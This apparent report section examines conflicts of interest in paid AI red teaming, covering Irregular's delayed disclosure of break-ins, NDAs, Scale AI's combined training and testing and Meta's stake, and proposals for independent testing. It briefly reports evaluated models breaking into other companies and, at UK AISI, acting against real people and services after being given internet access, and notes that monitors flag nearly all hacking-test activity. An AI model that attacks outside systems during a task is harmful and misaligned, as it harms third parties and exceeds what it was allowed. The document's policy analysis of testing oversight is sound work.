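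A red teaming firm has a commercial reason to look hard for problems, because one that never finds anything will struggle to sell its next test. It has much less reason to publicise what it finds. Nothing in the disclosures suggests that Irregular softened a result for a client. But it did fit the public disclosure of the break-ins around its clients' plans, and wrote that it had timed its account to follow comments from "all relevant customers". Google's confirmation came only in September.

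Non-disclosure agreements reinforce this. They legitimately protect unreleased models and working jailbreaks. But an agreement that covers everything a tester learns can also cover an accident that harmed somebody outside the contract, and that person cannot force disclosure.

Many vendors sell more than tests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Irregular offers defensive tools, that OpenAI cites the firm's evaluations in several system cards, and that Anthropic and the British government use its framework for scoring cyber risk. Irregular has also proposed rules for when models should refuse cybersecurity requests. The same few experts can therefore help decide what counts as dangerous, measure it and sell protection against it. If they overlook a risk, developers and governments may overlook it too.

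A vendor that sells training data has a different conflict. If it supplies examples of attacks to make a model safer, and the same people later write the test, the model will already have been trained on their usual methods. It may therefore do better on their test than on one written by people whose attacks were not in its training data. Scale AI's combined training and testing of NVIDIA's Nemotron models has this weakness, even if everyone involved was careful.

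### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake without voting rights. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence but kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale also supplied several of Meta's competitors, and within days Reuters reported that Google, its largest customer, planned to stop using Scale. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year for training data. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, although it had begun to withdraw before the deal.

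Scale promised to protect customers' data and remain independent. Rival developers worried mainly about secrecy, because the questions they send to a data supplier can reveal what their next model is meant to do. Red teaming is at least as sensitive, because the vendor learns which attacks work on an unreleased model. A competitor could use that knowledge to judge the model's weaknesses or plan its own launch.

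Google and OpenAI could leave Scale because other companies sell training data. Firms that can build realistic hacking tests or assess answers about pathogens are harder to replace. Scale still publishes rankings, such as FORTRESS, that compare developers' models. Nobody has shown that Meta's stake in Scale changed a score, but it gives readers one more reason to want an outsider to check the private prompts.

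### What developers get from paid vendors

Developers have good reasons to keep hiring these firms. Anthropic uses outside partners because they offer an independent view and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. Contracts and confidentiality let it share models that it would never give to the public. Irregular also usually completes an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours, so a developer can act on the result before a launch, whereas an academic study that appears six months later would be too late.

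But two or three days is very little time to verify an environment and read the logs of thousands of simulations. Irregular says the incidents usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything in a hacking test as suspicious. A client that pays for a fast answer should ask how much of that time the vendor spends checking the test itself.

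Government testers have also had accidents. In late July, UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access for a cyber evaluation, and some of them acted against real people and services. The institute detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. A week later it published the number of incidents, named the models and promised an independent review. It had no paying client, so it didn't have to wait for a client's announcement before publishing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations.

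### Proposals for more independent testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers should promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. This would mostly help people without a contract, because a hired vendor already has permission to attack the model but not to discuss the results. A developer also cannot excuse a break-in at another company, so the promise would leave open the questions of liability that the Irregular incidents raised.

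A right to publish would address the vendor's problem more directly. Red teaming contracts could copy the 30-day limit on publication review from NIST's standard research agreements and set a separate deadline for accidents that affect outsiders. If Irregular had been free to name its affected clients 30 days after notifying them, the public would have heard about Google by the end of August. But developers might respond by giving vendors less access or hiring firms that ask for weaker publication rights, unless regulators required the clause in every contract.

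Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the incidents shows that a developer will sometimes accept broad scrutiny. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation initially lasts eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. Anthropic agreed to this after a public failure, but a buyer of ordinary red teaming could ask for similar access before anything goes wrong.

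Paying testers with money that developers don't control would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Governments can do this through contracts and grants, or developers could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the testers. The federally funded research centres proposed as assessors under Executive Order 14409 would be one example. A developer could still hire a vendor to find weaknesses privately, while a tester it doesn't pay checks its public claims.

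Independent funding doesn't guarantee access, however. UK AISI is publicly funded, but when Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, it had no power to insist (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The EU's AI Office has more power because the law lets it run its own evaluations.
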